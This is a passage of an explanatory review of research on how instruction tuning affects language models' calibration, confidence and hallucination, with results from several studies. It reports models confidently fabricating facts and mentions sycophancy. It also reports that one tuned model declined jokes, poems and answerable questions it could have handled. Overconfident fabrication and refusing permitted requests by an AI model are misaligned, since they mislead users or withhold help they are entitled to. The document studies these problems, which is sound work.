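Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this an ownership bias. They suggest that a model treats an answer in its own turn as evidence that it had good reason to give that answer. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, would have the opposite effect and favour answers in the user's turn. The researchers supplied the answers, so the bias follows an answer's position in the conversation even when the model did not write it. The wording of the prompts may also have contributed, at least to the stated percentages,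 because one version asked about "your answer" and the other about "the answer".

These experiments compare two positions within the same instruct model, so they don't establish that SFT created the bias. Evaluators can still reduce it without further training by moving the model's answer into a user turn before asking for its confidence, which brought calibration close to the base models' level in these experiments.

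### When token probabilities and stated confidence diverge

In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026) measured token probabilities and stated confidence in three matched pairs of models (Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B). They tested each pair on three multiple-choice tests, MMLU, ARC-Easy (school science) and CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge), which gives nine comparisons.

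The instruct models were more confident on both measures in all nine comparisons. Changes in accuracy ranged from a 2.7-point loss to an 11.8-point gain, so Proskurina and colleagues' description of them as limited fits several comparisons but not all. Mistral on MMLU is the clearest case of confidence rising without a similar gain in accuracy. Its accuracy was 59.6% before instruction tuning and 59.7% after, but it put far more probability on its preferred option, which raised the ECE of its token probabilities from 0.012 to 0.223.

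Token-probability ECE rose in all nine comparisons, but the ECE of stated confidence fell in six because most of the base models had stated too little confidence. On ARC-Easy, the Llama base model was right 82.2% of the time but stated an average confidence of 49.2%. The instruct version was equally accurate and stated 90.4%. ECE fell from 0.330 to 0.085 because the model went from understating its confidence by 33 points to overstating it by 8.

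Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that stated confidence also became less calibrated. Its average ECE was 0.39 for the base models, 0.55 for the instruct models with a plain prompt and 0.61 with the chat template. They asked about all four options, three of which are always wrong, whereas Proskurina and colleagues asked only about the answer the model had chosen, which was usually right. Suppose a model states 90% confidence in every answer. If it is asked only about its own choices and 80% of them are right, its ECE is 0.10. If it is asked about all four options, only 25% are right and its ECE is 0.65. The results are therefore compatible with instruct models that state high confidence in almost any answer, which raises ECE only slightly when most of the answers they are asked about are right.

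### Confidence in generated code

In *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation*, Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026) measured whether a model is still more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones, which ECE doesn't show. They compared the base and instruct versions of two coding models on MBPP+, a set of 378 introductory programming tasks, and checked the programs by running tests. They defined confidence as the average probability of a program's tokens.

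OpenCoder's confidence on failing programs rose from 0.8685 to 0.9224. Its confidence on passing programs rose by a similar amount, so the model became no better at telling the two apart. Its AUROC went from 0.523 to 0.509, both close to chance, and the 95% confidence interval for the change was −0.091 to +0.065.

The added confidence did little to help choose which programs to trust. OpenCoder's instruct version passed the tests on 71.2% of the tasks. When Rathnasuriya and Yang kept only the 10% of its programs with the highest confidence, 71.05% passed.

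Instruction tuning also made DeepSeek-Coder more confident in failing programs, but its confidence became better at distinguishing passing programs from failing ones. The base model had an AUROC of 0.439, meaning it tended to be more confident in programs that failed than in those that passed. After instruction tuning, the AUROC was 0.565, which is still a weak signal. The confidence interval for the gain ran from 0.045 to 0.209.

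These results warrant caution because the base and instruct models failed on different tasks, so the averages for failing programs aren't taken over the same tasks before and after training. In addition, token probabilities measure how predictable the code is, and a conventional-looking program can fail because of one wrong comparison.

Rathnasuriya and Yang also tried to correct the confidence scores by fitting a curve that converts them into estimated chances of passing. This greatly reduced the errors in the probabilities, but the corrected scores predicted success barely better than giving every program the model's overall pass rate. Rescaling can fix calibration on average, but it can't make the scores better at ranking programs by how likely they are to pass.

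### Which training stage is responsible

OpenAI drew attention to the problem in its 2023 GPT-4 technical report. A plot showed that the base model's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy, and that the match was much worse after post-training. The plot did not show whether SFT or reinforcement learning caused the decline. Few developers have followed up. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and OLMo 3, and found no calibration results in any of them.

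*On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) followed one model through the stages of training and found that SFT harmed its calibration. The researchers fine-tuned LLaMA 7B for three passes over equal-sized samples of Alpaca's training data, which an OpenAI model had generated, and OpenAssistant, which volunteers had written. They then measured token probabilities as the model continued ordinary text, produced the first token of a name in a Wikipedia passage, and answered MMLU questions.

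Calibration generally worsened on all three tasks, and more passes over the data worsened it further. Accuracy stayed roughly stable. Alpaca's data did more harm than OpenAssistant's. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to Alpaca's more uniform examples, though they describe the explanation as mostly intuition. Training with LoRA greatly limited the damage, and further passes often changed expected calibration error by only about 0.001. On MMLU, one pass over OpenAssistant or one pass of LoRA training on Alpaca left the model slightly better calibrated than the base model.

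When Zhu and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to the model tuned on Alpaca, its calibration did not get significantly worse. This doesn't show that reinforcement learning is harmless to calibration in general. They used LoRA, which had already limited the changes during SFT, and the model was badly calibrated beforehand.

Nakkiran and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Zhu and colleagues. They compared the base version of Mistral 7B with two versions of Zephyr, an assistant built on it, one saved after SFT and the other after DPO. The base and SFT versions were better calibrated than the DPO version, which was significantly miscalibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues measured confidence by agreement among samples, whereas Zhu and colleagues used the probability of a single token. The studies also used different training data and test questions. Each followed only one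 base model, so neither establishes how much of the loss in calibration usually comes from each stage.

A related experiment on OLMo 2 suggests that both stages contribute. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked models to make random choices with given probabilities, such as A 70% of the time and B 30%. They repeated each request 200 times and measured how far the results were from the target, on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (the largest possible difference). The average distance was 0.236 for the base model, 0.321 after SFT, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after reinforcement learning. SFT accounts for about 40% of the total increase.

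Jang and colleagues also scaled the SFT update by adding less or more than the full change in weights to the base model. The distance grew with the size of the update, reaching 0.317 with the full change and 0.410 with 125% of it. Not all further training has this effect. Qwen2.5-Coder, which had further pre-training on code, scored 0.168, compared with 0.203 for its base model and 0.540 for the instruct version.

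This experiment exposes a weakness in using agreement between a model's answers to measure its confidence, though it doesn't measure calibration on facts. If a tuned model repeats one option even when told to vary its choices, 50 identical answers to a factual question are weaker evidence that it is sure. Instruct models' explanations also became more alike across samples in all nine of Proskurina and colleagues' comparisons.

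Preference training can also cause overconfidence, through mechanisms of its own. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) attributes the problem to preference collapse, in which a model learns to favour certain responses too strongly and does the same on multiple-choice questions. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite another explanation from earlier work, that reward models often score confident answers highly whether or not they are right. Du and colleagues tested entropy neurons, units inside the network thought to regulate confidence, and found that they did not account for the difference between base and post-trained models.

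SFT and DPO together can greatly worsen a model's calibration, but the damage can be partly reversed. A Llama 3.1 8B model trained with both had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.252 on the medical questions in MedMCQA. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) reduced this to 0.054 by using the base model's confidence to correct the tuned model's, without needing the right answers. The result doesn't show how much of the error came from SFT and how much from DPO, but it suggests that the base model's confidence remains a useful reference after both.

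### Why the SFT loss should preserve calibration

Nakkiran and colleagues expected the SFT version of Mistral to stay well calibrated because SFT uses the same kind of loss as pre-training. That loss is a proper scoring rule, which means a model gets the best average score by giving each outcome a probability equal to its true frequency.

Take a group of questions on which the model gives its preferred answer a probability *p*, and suppose that the example answer agrees with it a share *q* of the time. Counting every other answer as a single alternative, the average loss is

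$$L(p) = -q \log p - (1-q)\log(1-p)$$

The slope of this curve is zero only at *p* = *q*, where the loss is lowest. If the model assigns 70% probability to answers that are right 60% of the time, its average loss is 0.696. Lowering its confidence to 60% reduces the loss to 0.673, while raising it to 90% increases the loss to 0.984. Training that minimises this loss therefore discourages both overconfidence and underconfidence.

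A language model doesn't adjust one number for each answer, so Nakkiran and colleagues extended the argument to whole sentences. They proved that a model is perfectly calibrated on a set of questions if and only if no adjustment of a certain kind can lower its loss there. The adjustment raises or lowers the probability of every wording of the model's most probable answer, by an amount that depends only on its confidence in that answer. They then assume, with only partial theoretical support, that training finds any such improvement that is easy to learn.

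To make the adjustment, the model needs an estimate of its own confidence before it writes the first token. For example, to change the probability of a sentence that begins "The capital", it needs a rough estimate of how likely it is to end up answering "Paris". Nakkiran and colleagues tested this on school mathematics problems by training small LoRA adapters to predict the spread of a model's answers from the question alone. Across Qwen2.5 base models of different sizes and three answer styles, calibration was better where this prediction was easier to learn.

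Their broader results also fit the theory. In more than 650 experiments on four sets of questions, nearly all base models that answered directly were well calibrated, including models with fewer than a billion parameters. Many instruct models were not, and most of those were overconfident.

### Where the argument stops

The argument applies only to questions like those in the training data. Minimising the loss on SFT examples calibrates a model to those examples, but may worsen the calibration it learned from a much wider range of text. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned on instructions but tested on web text, Wikipedia and exam questions, so the worse calibration they found doesn't contradict the argument. Nakkiran and colleagues would expect calibration to fail on TruthfulQA, because its questions are unlike a typical sample of training text.

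The loss on new examples can rise while the loss on the training examples keeps falling. Developers usually stop pre-training before this happens. SFT datasets are much smaller, and a model that sees the same answers several times can start to memorise them. It then gives each memorised answer a probability close to 1, and that excess confidence can spread to questions it hasn't seen. Memorisation would explain why the damage in Zhu and colleagues' experiments grew with each pass through the data, and why LoRA, which leaves less room to memorise, protected against it. Both results could also occur because the model gradually loses what it learned in pre-training.

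Step-by-step reasoning also weakens the argument, because a model often can't predict its final answer to a hard problem before working through it. Base models that reasoned before answering mathematics questions became underconfident. On the easier problems, their most common answer was almost always right, but too many individual attempts reached a different one. Instruct models that reasoned were underconfident on the easier set and overconfident on the harder one. The theory doesn't apply to DPO or reinforcement learning, because neither minimises this loss, though they may still leave a model well calibrated.

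The most important limit for honesty is that well-calibrated token probabilities don't ensure that a model expresses its uncertainty in words. If the example answers name obscure authors' birthplaces that the model can't recall, the model lowers its loss by spreading probability over several plausible towns, so its token probabilities can remain well calibrated. But if the examples never hedge, each sampled reply will still name a single town as if the model were certain.

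## Training answers that go beyond what the model knows

The people who write example answers for SFT know facts that the model doesn't. A model can copy the confident form of their answers without the knowledge behind them, so it may learn to give a definite answer whether or not it can recall the fact. Experiments on small open models support this explanation. In the most detailed experiment, models trained only on facts they could already recall made far fewer false claims, partly because they declined to answer many more questions.

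### The imitation argument

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, set out the argument in an April 2023 public lecture at the University of California, Berkeley. Berkeley News later released the lecture as a podcast episode, *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful*. Researchers also call supervised fine-tuning behaviour cloning, because the model copies recorded behaviour.

According to a summary by The Decoder, a technology news site, Schulman described a pre-trained model as containing a graph of facts. Fine-tuning teaches the model a procedure for turning those facts into answers. For example, a training question might ask for the genre of Star Wars, with the answer "Sci-Fi". If the graph contains that fact, the model learns to find and state it. Another question might ask for the title of the spin-off film about Han Solo, with the answer "Solo". If the model has never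 learned about the film, it can't find the title in its graph, but training still raises the probability of that title. Training on a correct answer can therefore teach the model to produce a plausible title when it doesn't know the real one.

Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, an essay that restates and extends the lecture, describes two things a model could learn from an example whose answer it doesn't know. It might memorise that answer, which does no harm but doesn't help with other questions. Or it might learn a general rule from such examples, which would be to make up a suitable answer. Developers want SFT to generalise because they can't write an example for every question, but generalising from these examples teaches the model to fabricate.

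The argument applies to questions that a model must answer from memory, not to tasks like summarising a supplied text or writing a story. Conversely, if the writer of a training answer says "I don't know" to a question the model could have answered, the model learns to withhold answers it could give.

Both problems can occur when a larger model writes the training examples, as one did for Alpaca. Schulman predicted that a smaller model trained on ChatGPT's answers would hallucinate more, because it knows less than ChatGPT. Goldberg adds that the smaller model may also learn to decline questions that it could answer but ChatGPT couldn't.

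One reader of Goldberg's essay objected that the SFT models in OpenAI's InstructGPT paper hallucinated less than the base models. But OpenAI counted hallucinations there on tasks such as summarisation, where the facts should come from the supplied text, so the result doesn't contradict the argument. Other readers noted that fine-tuning usually changes weights throughout the network, so the model could learn that the film is called "Solo". It could, but that wouldn't help it name other films it doesn't know. Gekhman and colleagues found in 2024 that fine-tuning on unknown facts did increase hallucination on closed-book questions.

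### An unknown birth year

A small example shows how the SFT loss produces this behaviour. Someone asks when a little-known novelist was born. The model has a rough idea of when she wrote, which leaves ten equally plausible years, 1931 to 1940. The example answers to such questions all take the form "She was born in 1934", because the people who wrote them knew the year or looked it up. The answer that best imitates these writers follows

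$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_h P(h \mid x)\,P(y \mid x, h)$$

where *x* is the question, *h* is a possible birth year and *y* is the written answer. The last term describes how a writer who knows the year would answer. A model that doesn't know the year can only average over the years it considers possible. Sampling an answer from this average has the same effect as picking a year at random and then writing as if one had looked it up.

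The model gives each year a probability of 0.1, so its average loss on the year is log 10, or 2.30, the lowest it can reach without more information. Its token probabilities are well calibrated, since each year is correct 10% of the time. But the reader sees "She was born in 1934", which is worded just like an answer about George Washington and has the wrong year nine times out of ten.

An honest reply would increase the loss. Suppose the model gives "I don't know" a probability of *a* and divides the rest equally among the ten years. If the example answers always state a year, the average loss is

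$$L(a) = \log 10 - \log(1-a)$$

This is 3.00 at *a* = 0.5, compared with 2.30 at *a* = 0. Training therefore pushes the probability of admitting ignorance towards zero. It does the same to a hedge such as "probably around 1935", because any probability the model gives the hedge is taken from the wording in the examples.

If a share *s* of the examples about unknown birth years instead said "I don't know", the loss would be lowest at *a* = *s*. This leads to the testable prediction that a model's replies to questions it can't answer should resemble the answers it saw during training for other questions it couldn't answer.

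### Changing the answers to unfamiliar questions

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, tested this prediction on Llama 2 7B. They fine-tuned the model several times and varied the answers attached to unfamiliar examples, meaning those that needed knowledge the base model lacked. They expected the model to settle on a "blind guess" for such examples, the single distribution of answers that gives the lowest total loss:

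$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{i \in D_{\text{unf}}} -\log P(y_i)$$

*D*_unf is the set of unfamiliar examples, and *y*_i is the answer in example *i*. The solution gives every answer a probability equal to its frequency in that set, regardless of the question.

Kang and colleagues ran one experiment on MMLU, where the possible answers are the letters A to D. They counted a question as unfamiliar if the base model gave the correct letter a probability below about 70%, and unfamiliar questions made up half of each training set. In one set, the four letters were equally common as answers. In the other, the answers to familiar questions were still spread evenly, but the answers to unfamiliar ones were half B and half C.

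Both models favoured the correct letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the model trained on the even spread moved towards giving each letter 25%, while the other moved towards 50% B and 50% C. The familiar examples were spread evenly across the letters in both training sets, so they can't explain the difference.

The second experiment used TriviaQA, a collection of general-knowledge questions with short answers. Kang and colleagues sampled 12 answers to each question from the base model and called the question unfamiliar if more than six were wrong. They then trained three models:

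| Answers in the training data | Behaviour as test questions became less familiar |
|---|---|
| Correct answers throughout | More wrong answers |
| "I don't know" for unfamiliar questions, correct answers for the rest | More "I don't know" |
| The same number of "I don't know" answers, placed without regard to familiarity | "I don't know" about equally often at every level |

The last two models were trained on equally many "I don't know" answers, but only one learned when to give them. These answers therefore have to be paired with questions that the particular model can't answer. Refusal-aware tuning builds on this idea. Kang and colleagues plot these results without giving scores, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size.

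Reinforcement learning doesn't automatically solve the problem. Schulman argued that SFT could supply phrases for expressing uncertainty, and that reinforcement learning was needed to teach a model when to use them. Kang and colleagues tried two scoring rules. Both gave 2 points for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one, but the first gave −3 for abstaining and the second gave 0. A random guess among four letters scores −1.75 on average, which is better than −3 but worse than 0. Under the second rule, answering scores better on average than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above 60%. The model trained with the first rule guessed on unfamiliar questions, and the model trained with the second abstained.

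The reward model used in reinforcement learning can also have gaps in its knowledge. In another experiment, Kang and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B to write short biographies and plot summaries, using the opening sentences of Wikipedia articles as example answers. They then continued with reinforcement learning, using one of two reward models, both also built on Llama 2 7B, to judge whether claims were true. One was trained on answers by GPT-3.5, which included many true facts that Llama couldn't verify, and it rated unfamiliar claims as true too readily. The other was trained on Llama's own answers, in which unfamiliar claims were mostly false.

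Of the SFT model's claims, 47% were true in biographies and 45% in plot summaries. Reinforcement learning raised these figures to 53% and 54% with the lenient reward model, and to 64% and 80% with the stricter one. Overall, the model trained with the stricter reward still made at least as many true claims as the SFT model. When asked about *Sam and Friends*, a puppet series, the SFT model described a yellow dog that lived with a boy named Jimmy. The model trained with the stricter reward said only that it was a series of short films featuring puppets, which is still wrong about the format.

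These experiments trained each model on one narrow task and tested it on questions from the same source. Real questions tend to be partly familiar. The model in the birth-year example knows enough to rule out most years, so its guess is partly informed. Kang and colleagues leave such intermediate cases open. An answer to an ordinary request can also combine facts the model knows with others it doesn't.

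### Checking each claim against the base model

*Stick to What You Know* deals with such mixed answers by testing every claim separately. The researchers took 3,468 requests and answers from the English part of OpenAssistant, the volunteer-written dataset, and had OpenAI's GPT-5 mini split the answers into about 64,300 claims. About 62% of these depended on stored knowledge, including some facts that the answer never states, such as the number of lines in a haiku. The rest were opinions, matters of context or general reasoning, and the researchers always kept them.

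GPT-5 mini then wrote five differently worded questions about each knowledge-dependent claim. The base model answered each question twice, and GPT-5 mini judged whether each of the ten answers supported the claim, contradicted it or had nothing to do with it. A claim counted as known if it met two conditions:

- at least two of the five questions drew a supporting answer
- no more than two of them drew a contradicting answer.

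By this test, Qwen3-4B-Base could reliably recall 79.4% of the knowledge-dependent claims in the volunteers' answers, and OLMo 3 7B could recall 80.7%. GPT-5 mini then rewrote the answers without the claims each model could not reliably recall, a procedure called Recall Rewrite. If too little remained, it replaced the answer with a statement that it had insufficient information. For Qwen, it replaced 302 answers this way. The other answers went from an average of 18.5 claims to 16.5, and more than a third of them lost no claims.

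One volunteer had written that dark matter makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe. Qwen answered 27% all ten times, which is dark matter's share of the universe's total mass and energy. The rewritten answer leaves out the figure and keeps the rest. Another volunteer answer correctly identified a lyric from "Dear Prudence" by the Beatles, but Qwen attributed it to U2's "Beautiful Day" every time. Nothing useful remained, so that answer was replaced with an abstention.

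The test makes mistakes. It removed the claim that Warsaw became the capital of Poland-Lithuania in 1596 because three of the ten answers named the wrong city, even though nine gave the right year. About 5% of the removed claims were supported by at least six of the ten answers, and 19% were contradicted by none. The rewriting also turned seven answers into abstentions even though the test had removed nothing from them, including an answer to a simple logic puzzle about pizza.

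The share of claims that count as known to Qwen also depends on how strict the test is. The share is 53.6% if the test requires two supporting answers to each of at least three questions, and 84.7% if it ignores contradictions.

### FLAME, UNIT and the new methods

The researchers compared Recall Rewrite with two earlier ways of keeping training answers within a model's knowledge. FLAME, which Lin and colleagues proposed in 2024, replaces the human answers to knowledge-seeking requests with answers from the base model, but keeps those to other requests, such as requests for summaries. The base model hasn't learned to follow instructions, so its prompt includes several similar examples. FLAME is based on the assumption that a model's own answers contain only what it knows.

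UNIT, by Wu and colleagues (2025), keeps the human answers but removes claims for which the model's uncertainty seems high. The version in this comparison measures the probability the model assigns to each claim in context and removes claims below a threshold. This takes less computation than collecting ten answers from the base model for every claim. But token probabilities also depend on a claim's wording and position in the answer, so they are only a rough measure of the model's knowledge.

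The researchers added their own method, Evidence Rewrite. Like FLAME, it starts with the base model's own answers, but it checks them against Wikipedia and removes unsupported claims before training.

All versions used the same requests and training settings. The researchers tested the resulting Qwen models with prompts about 500 people who have Wikipedia pages and with WildHalu, which covers 500 subjects from areas such as computing, finance and geography. About half of these subjects have no Wikipedia page. The share in the table is the percentage of claims that the evidence supported, excluding abstentions and claims that the evidence could neither confirm nor refute.

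| Method | WildHalu: abstentions | WildHalu: supported claims | WildHalu: share | Biographies: abstentions | Biographies: supported claims | Biographies: share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SFT | 2 | 8,059 | 76.6% | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% |
| FLAME | 6 | 7,882 | 73.0% | 6 | 5,066 | 34.0% |
| UNIT | 0 | 8,111 | 81.2% | 3 | 5,043 | 45.1% |
| Evidence Rewrite | 1 | 7,842 | 80.1% | 6 | 3,663 | 42.3% |
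| Recall Rewrite | 55 | 6,157 | 84.2% | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% |

Recall Rewrite had the highest share of supported claims on both tests, 7.6 percentage points above standard SFT on WildHalu and 20.2 points above it on biographies. But it made the fewest supported claims and declined to describe about half of the people.

FLAME did slightly worse than standard SFT. A base model often makes up an answer when asked about something it doesn't know, and FLAME trains the model to imitate that answer, so it can teach guessing too. Checking the base model's answers first, as Evidence Rewrite does, raised the share of supported claims above that of standard SFT.

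Training the same Qwen base model on the far larger Tülu 3 mixture didn't help much. The resulting model's claims were supported 79.1% of the time on WildHalu and 34.4% of the time on biographies, and it abstained only once on each test.

### Better answers or fewer answers

A model can raise its share of supported claims by using its knowledge better or by leaving out what it would have gotten wrong. Recall Rewrite did both, but the mix of the two differed between the tests.

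The standard model and the Recall Rewrite model both wrote biographies for 248 of the people. For these people, the standard model averaged 14.7 true and 15.6 false claims, and the Recall Rewrite model averaged 10.3 true and 8.0 false. The share of true claims rose from about 49% to 56%, which accounts for roughly two fifths of the overall gain of 20.2 points. The rest came from the Recall Rewrite model declining to describe people about whom the standard model was mostly wrong. On WildHalu, the same comparison gives a rise from about 79% to 84%, around two thirds of the total gain.

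Another version of the experiment is consistent with this estimate. When the researchers kept the same rewritten answers but cut the abstentions in the training data from 302 to 100, the model declined 66 biographies instead of 252. Its share of supported claims was 43.9%, compared with 56.2% with all 302 abstentions and 36.0% with standard SFT. The roughly 200 missing abstentions, all short statements of ignorance, therefore accounted for more than half of the gain on biographies. On WildHalu, the same change lowered the share of supported claims by only 1.4 points.

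Even when it answered, the Recall Rewrite model gave fewer true details than the standard model. It sometimes gave correct information that the standard model had missed. For example, it correctly described Monocle3 as software for analysing gene activity in single cells, while the standard model wrongly described it as a brain implant. But it also said that Glaceon, a wingless Pokémon, has wings, and it made more false claims about Glaceon than the standard model did. The training reduced guessing but did not make the remaining guesses more reliable.

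UNIT provides better evidence that a model can make fewer false claims without making fewer true ones. The model trained with UNIT made almost the same number of supported claims as the one trained with standard SFT, and it hardly ever abstained. Based on the published shares, it made about a third fewer false claims on biographies and a quarter fewer on WildHalu.

Declining to answer can also be honest. The Recall Rewrite model declined to describe 248 people whom the standard model did describe. For 224 of them, fewer than 40% of the standard model's claims were correct, and it was mostly right about only one, the Brazilian president Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva. It described another, the Danish archer Maja Jager, as a Swedish singer. The Recall Rewrite model therefore abstained on biographies almost only when it had little accurate information to give. It was less selective on WildHalu, where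 the standard model was mostly right about 8 of the 55 subjects that the Recall Rewrite model skipped. For one of these, the blood thinner Lovenox, all 21 of the standard model's claims were correct.

The scores the researchers emphasise need some care for this reason. Their version of FActScore counts an abstention as fully correct. On biographies, the score rose from 34.1 under standard SFT to 76.4 under Recall Rewrite, but 50.4 of the 76.4 points came from the 252 abstentions. The biographies the model did write averaged about 52.

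The Recall Rewrite model also abstained on some requests that need no factual knowledge. It declined 30 of 541 prompts on an instruction-following test, mostly requests for jokes, poems and other creative writing. Its training data included mistaken abstentions on similar requests, so better rewriting might prevent much of this. The model did about as well as the standard one on the prompts it answered.

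### The same method on OLMo 3

Recall Rewrite also improved OLMo 3 7B, though by less on biographies:

| OLMo 3 7B model | WildHalu: abstentions | WildHalu: share | Biographies: abstentions | Biographies: supported claims | Biographies: share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SFT on OpenAssistant | 6 | 77.9% | 3 | 5,347 | 37.3% |
| Recall Rewrite on OpenAssistant | 40 | 82.7% | 120 | 3,730 | 47.3% |
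| Allen Institute, after SFT | 7 | 77.9% | 9 | 4,638 | 30.7% |
| Allen Institute, final | 29 | 78.5% | 229 | 4,860 | 51.8% |

The Recall Rewrite model beat all of the Allen Institute's checkpoints only on WildHalu. On biographies, the institute's final checkpoint made more supported claims, and a higher share of its claims were supported, while it declined to write about almost twice as many people. DPO and reinforcement learning thus worked better for little-known people than rewriting the SFT answers did. No one has tested whether combining the two approaches works better than either alone. The comparison also doesn't separate the effects of the training stages from those of the data, because the Allen Institute used its own, much larger datasets.

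### Questions without an answer

The researchers also tested the Qwen models on UnknownBench. The published precision and recall imply the following abstention rates, in percent, and refusal gaps, in points:

| Part of UnknownBench | Method | Abstains on unanswerable | Abstains on answerable | Refusal gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False premises | Standard SFT | 56.6 | 11.5 | 45.1 |
| False premises | Recall Rewrite | 64.1 | 22.5 | 41.6 |
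| Invented concepts | Standard SFT | 43.9 | 11.7 | 32.2 |
| Invented concepts | Recall Rewrite | 66.3 | 26.6 | 39.7 |
| Altered search queries | Standard SFT | 50.7 | 24.2 | 26.5 |
| Altered search queries | Recall Rewrite | 79.1 | 47.3 | 31.8 |

Recall Rewrite had the highest F1 on all three parts, at 68.7%, 68.8% and 69.9%. But always abstaining would score 66.7% on this even split of questions, so the refusal gap is more informative. The gap grew by 7.5 points on invented concepts and 5.3 on altered search queries, but shrank by 3.5 on false premises. Overall, Recall Rewrite brought a modest improvement in telling the two kinds of question apart and a large increase in abstention.

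The uneven result makes sense because Recall Rewrite removes facts that the model can't recall. That should help most with questions about unfamiliar subjects, whereas false-premise questions often depend on facts that the model already has. Some abstentions on answerable questions may also be honest, since a small model can't answer all of them.

### Varying only the share of known claims

The methods differ in several ways, so comparing their scores can't show that unknown claims cause the false statements. The researchers therefore built three more training sets for Qwen, all with the same prompts and each with 1,777 ordinary answers and 302 abstentions. The base model could recall all of the knowledge-dependent claims in one set, half in another and none in the third.

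| Known claims in training answers | WildHalu: abstentions | WildHalu: supported claims | WildHalu: share | Biographies: abstentions | Biographies: supported claims | Biographies: share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 97 | 5,418 | 84.7% | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 45 | 5,806 | 78.7% | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 22 | 4,458 | 79.0% | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% |

The most revealing result is the drop in abstentions. Every model was trained on 302 examples of admitting ignorance, but the number of people they declined to describe fell from 214 to 13 when half of the knowledge-dependent claims were unknown. If the ordinary answers contain only facts the model knows, it is trained to respond to gaps in its knowledge only with "I have insufficient information." Adding unknown facts means that confident statements about things it doesn't know far outnumber the admissions of ignorance, and the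 model learns to make such statements itself. Kang and colleagues' TriviaQA model, whose "I don't know" answers had no connection with what it knew, failed in much the same way.

On UnknownBench, the model trained only on known claims had the highest F1 on all three parts. On unanswerable questions that involved invented concepts or altered searches, the other two models abstained about as rarely as the standard SFT model did, and with lower precision.

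The models trained on 0% and 50% known claims had almost the same share of supported claims, so nearly all the improvement came between 50% and 100%. The original OpenAssistant answers lie in that range, with 79.4% of their knowledge-dependent claims known to Qwen, but standard SFT on them did no better than the 50% set. Removing only some of the unknown claims may therefore achieve little, although the researchers didn't test the points in between.

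The experiment used one base model and one dataset, and answer length varied between the sets. Answers contained an average of 16.5 claims in the fully known set, 13.8 in the mixed set and 12.6 in the unknown set, because unknown claims are rarer. Unknown claims are also probably about more obscure subjects than known ones, and some may be volunteers' mistakes, which a base model would contradict if it knew the correct facts.

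Forgetting could also explain why models make more false statements after training on unknown facts. Kaplan and colleagues (2026) attribute these statements to new facts interfering with those the model has already stored. The experiment can't rule this out, because the sets with more unknown claims also contained more new facts to learn. But forgetting alone would give a model more occasions to admit ignorance, and these models almost stopped doing so on biographies.

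## How learning new facts damages old ones

Fine-tuning on facts a model doesn't know can make it give wrong answers to questions it used to answer correctly. The damage grows as the model learns the new facts, and stopping training early avoids most of it. In the most detailed experiments, accuracy on well-known facts fell by about 15 points when half of the training examples contained new facts and stayed stable when none did. New facts seem to do the most harm to stored facts about similar names. The imitation argument is about a different problem, the habit of guessing about things the model never knew. A model could have both problems.

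### Sorting facts by how well a model recalls them

To measure this damage, researchers need to know which facts a model could recall before fine-tuning. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) worked this out for PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized base model from Google. They used questions from EntityQuestions, a Wikidata-based dataset of short factual questions, such as where a person was born or who founded a company.

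The researchers put four example questions and answers in front of each question to show the base model the format. They repeated this with ten different sets of examples. For each set, they collected one answer in which the model always chose the most probable next token and 16 answers in which it chose tokens partly at random. This gave 170 answers per question, which they used to sort the facts into four categories:

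| Category | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | All ten most-probable answers are right | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) |
| MaybeKnown | Some of the ten are right, but not all | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) |
| WeaklyKnown | None of the ten is right, but at least one random answer is | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (journalist) |
| Unknown | None of the 170 answers is right | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) |

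About a third of the questions were Unknown and about a quarter were HighlyKnown. The rule for Unknown is strict, since a single lucky answer in 170 moves a question out of the category. The rule can also label a known question Unknown, because an answer had to match the reference exactly. When the researchers checked 100 rejected answers, 90 were wrong, and the rest were paraphrases or answers that were more or less specific than the reference. The label was still mostly accurate. After fine-tuning on other questions, none of the models they compared answered more than 3.2% of the Unknown test questions correctly.

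### Slow learning, then damage

Gekhman and colleagues built training sets of 6,142 questions with different shares of Unknown examples and trained PaLM on each for 50 passes, until it could reproduce every training answer. The test questions covered the same 12 kinds of fact but were about different people, places and works, so a model could answer them only from what it had learned in pre-training.

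The model learned the unknown examples much more slowly than the known ones. Its accuracy on separate development questions usually peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the training data, when it could reproduce most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. As it learned the rest, its accuracy fell. With equal numbers of known and unknown examples, it answered 43.0% of the test questions correctly at the best stopping point and 38.8% after 50 passes.

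The unknown examples harmed the model only once it had learned them, and having fewer known examples does not explain the harm. Removing the unknown examples and training on the remaining known ones made almost no difference at the best stopping point. After 50 passes through the data, however, models trained with unknown examples did worse than those trained without them, and the gap grew with the share of unknown examples.

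The researchers summarised this with a linear regression fitted to results from every pass and every training set:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

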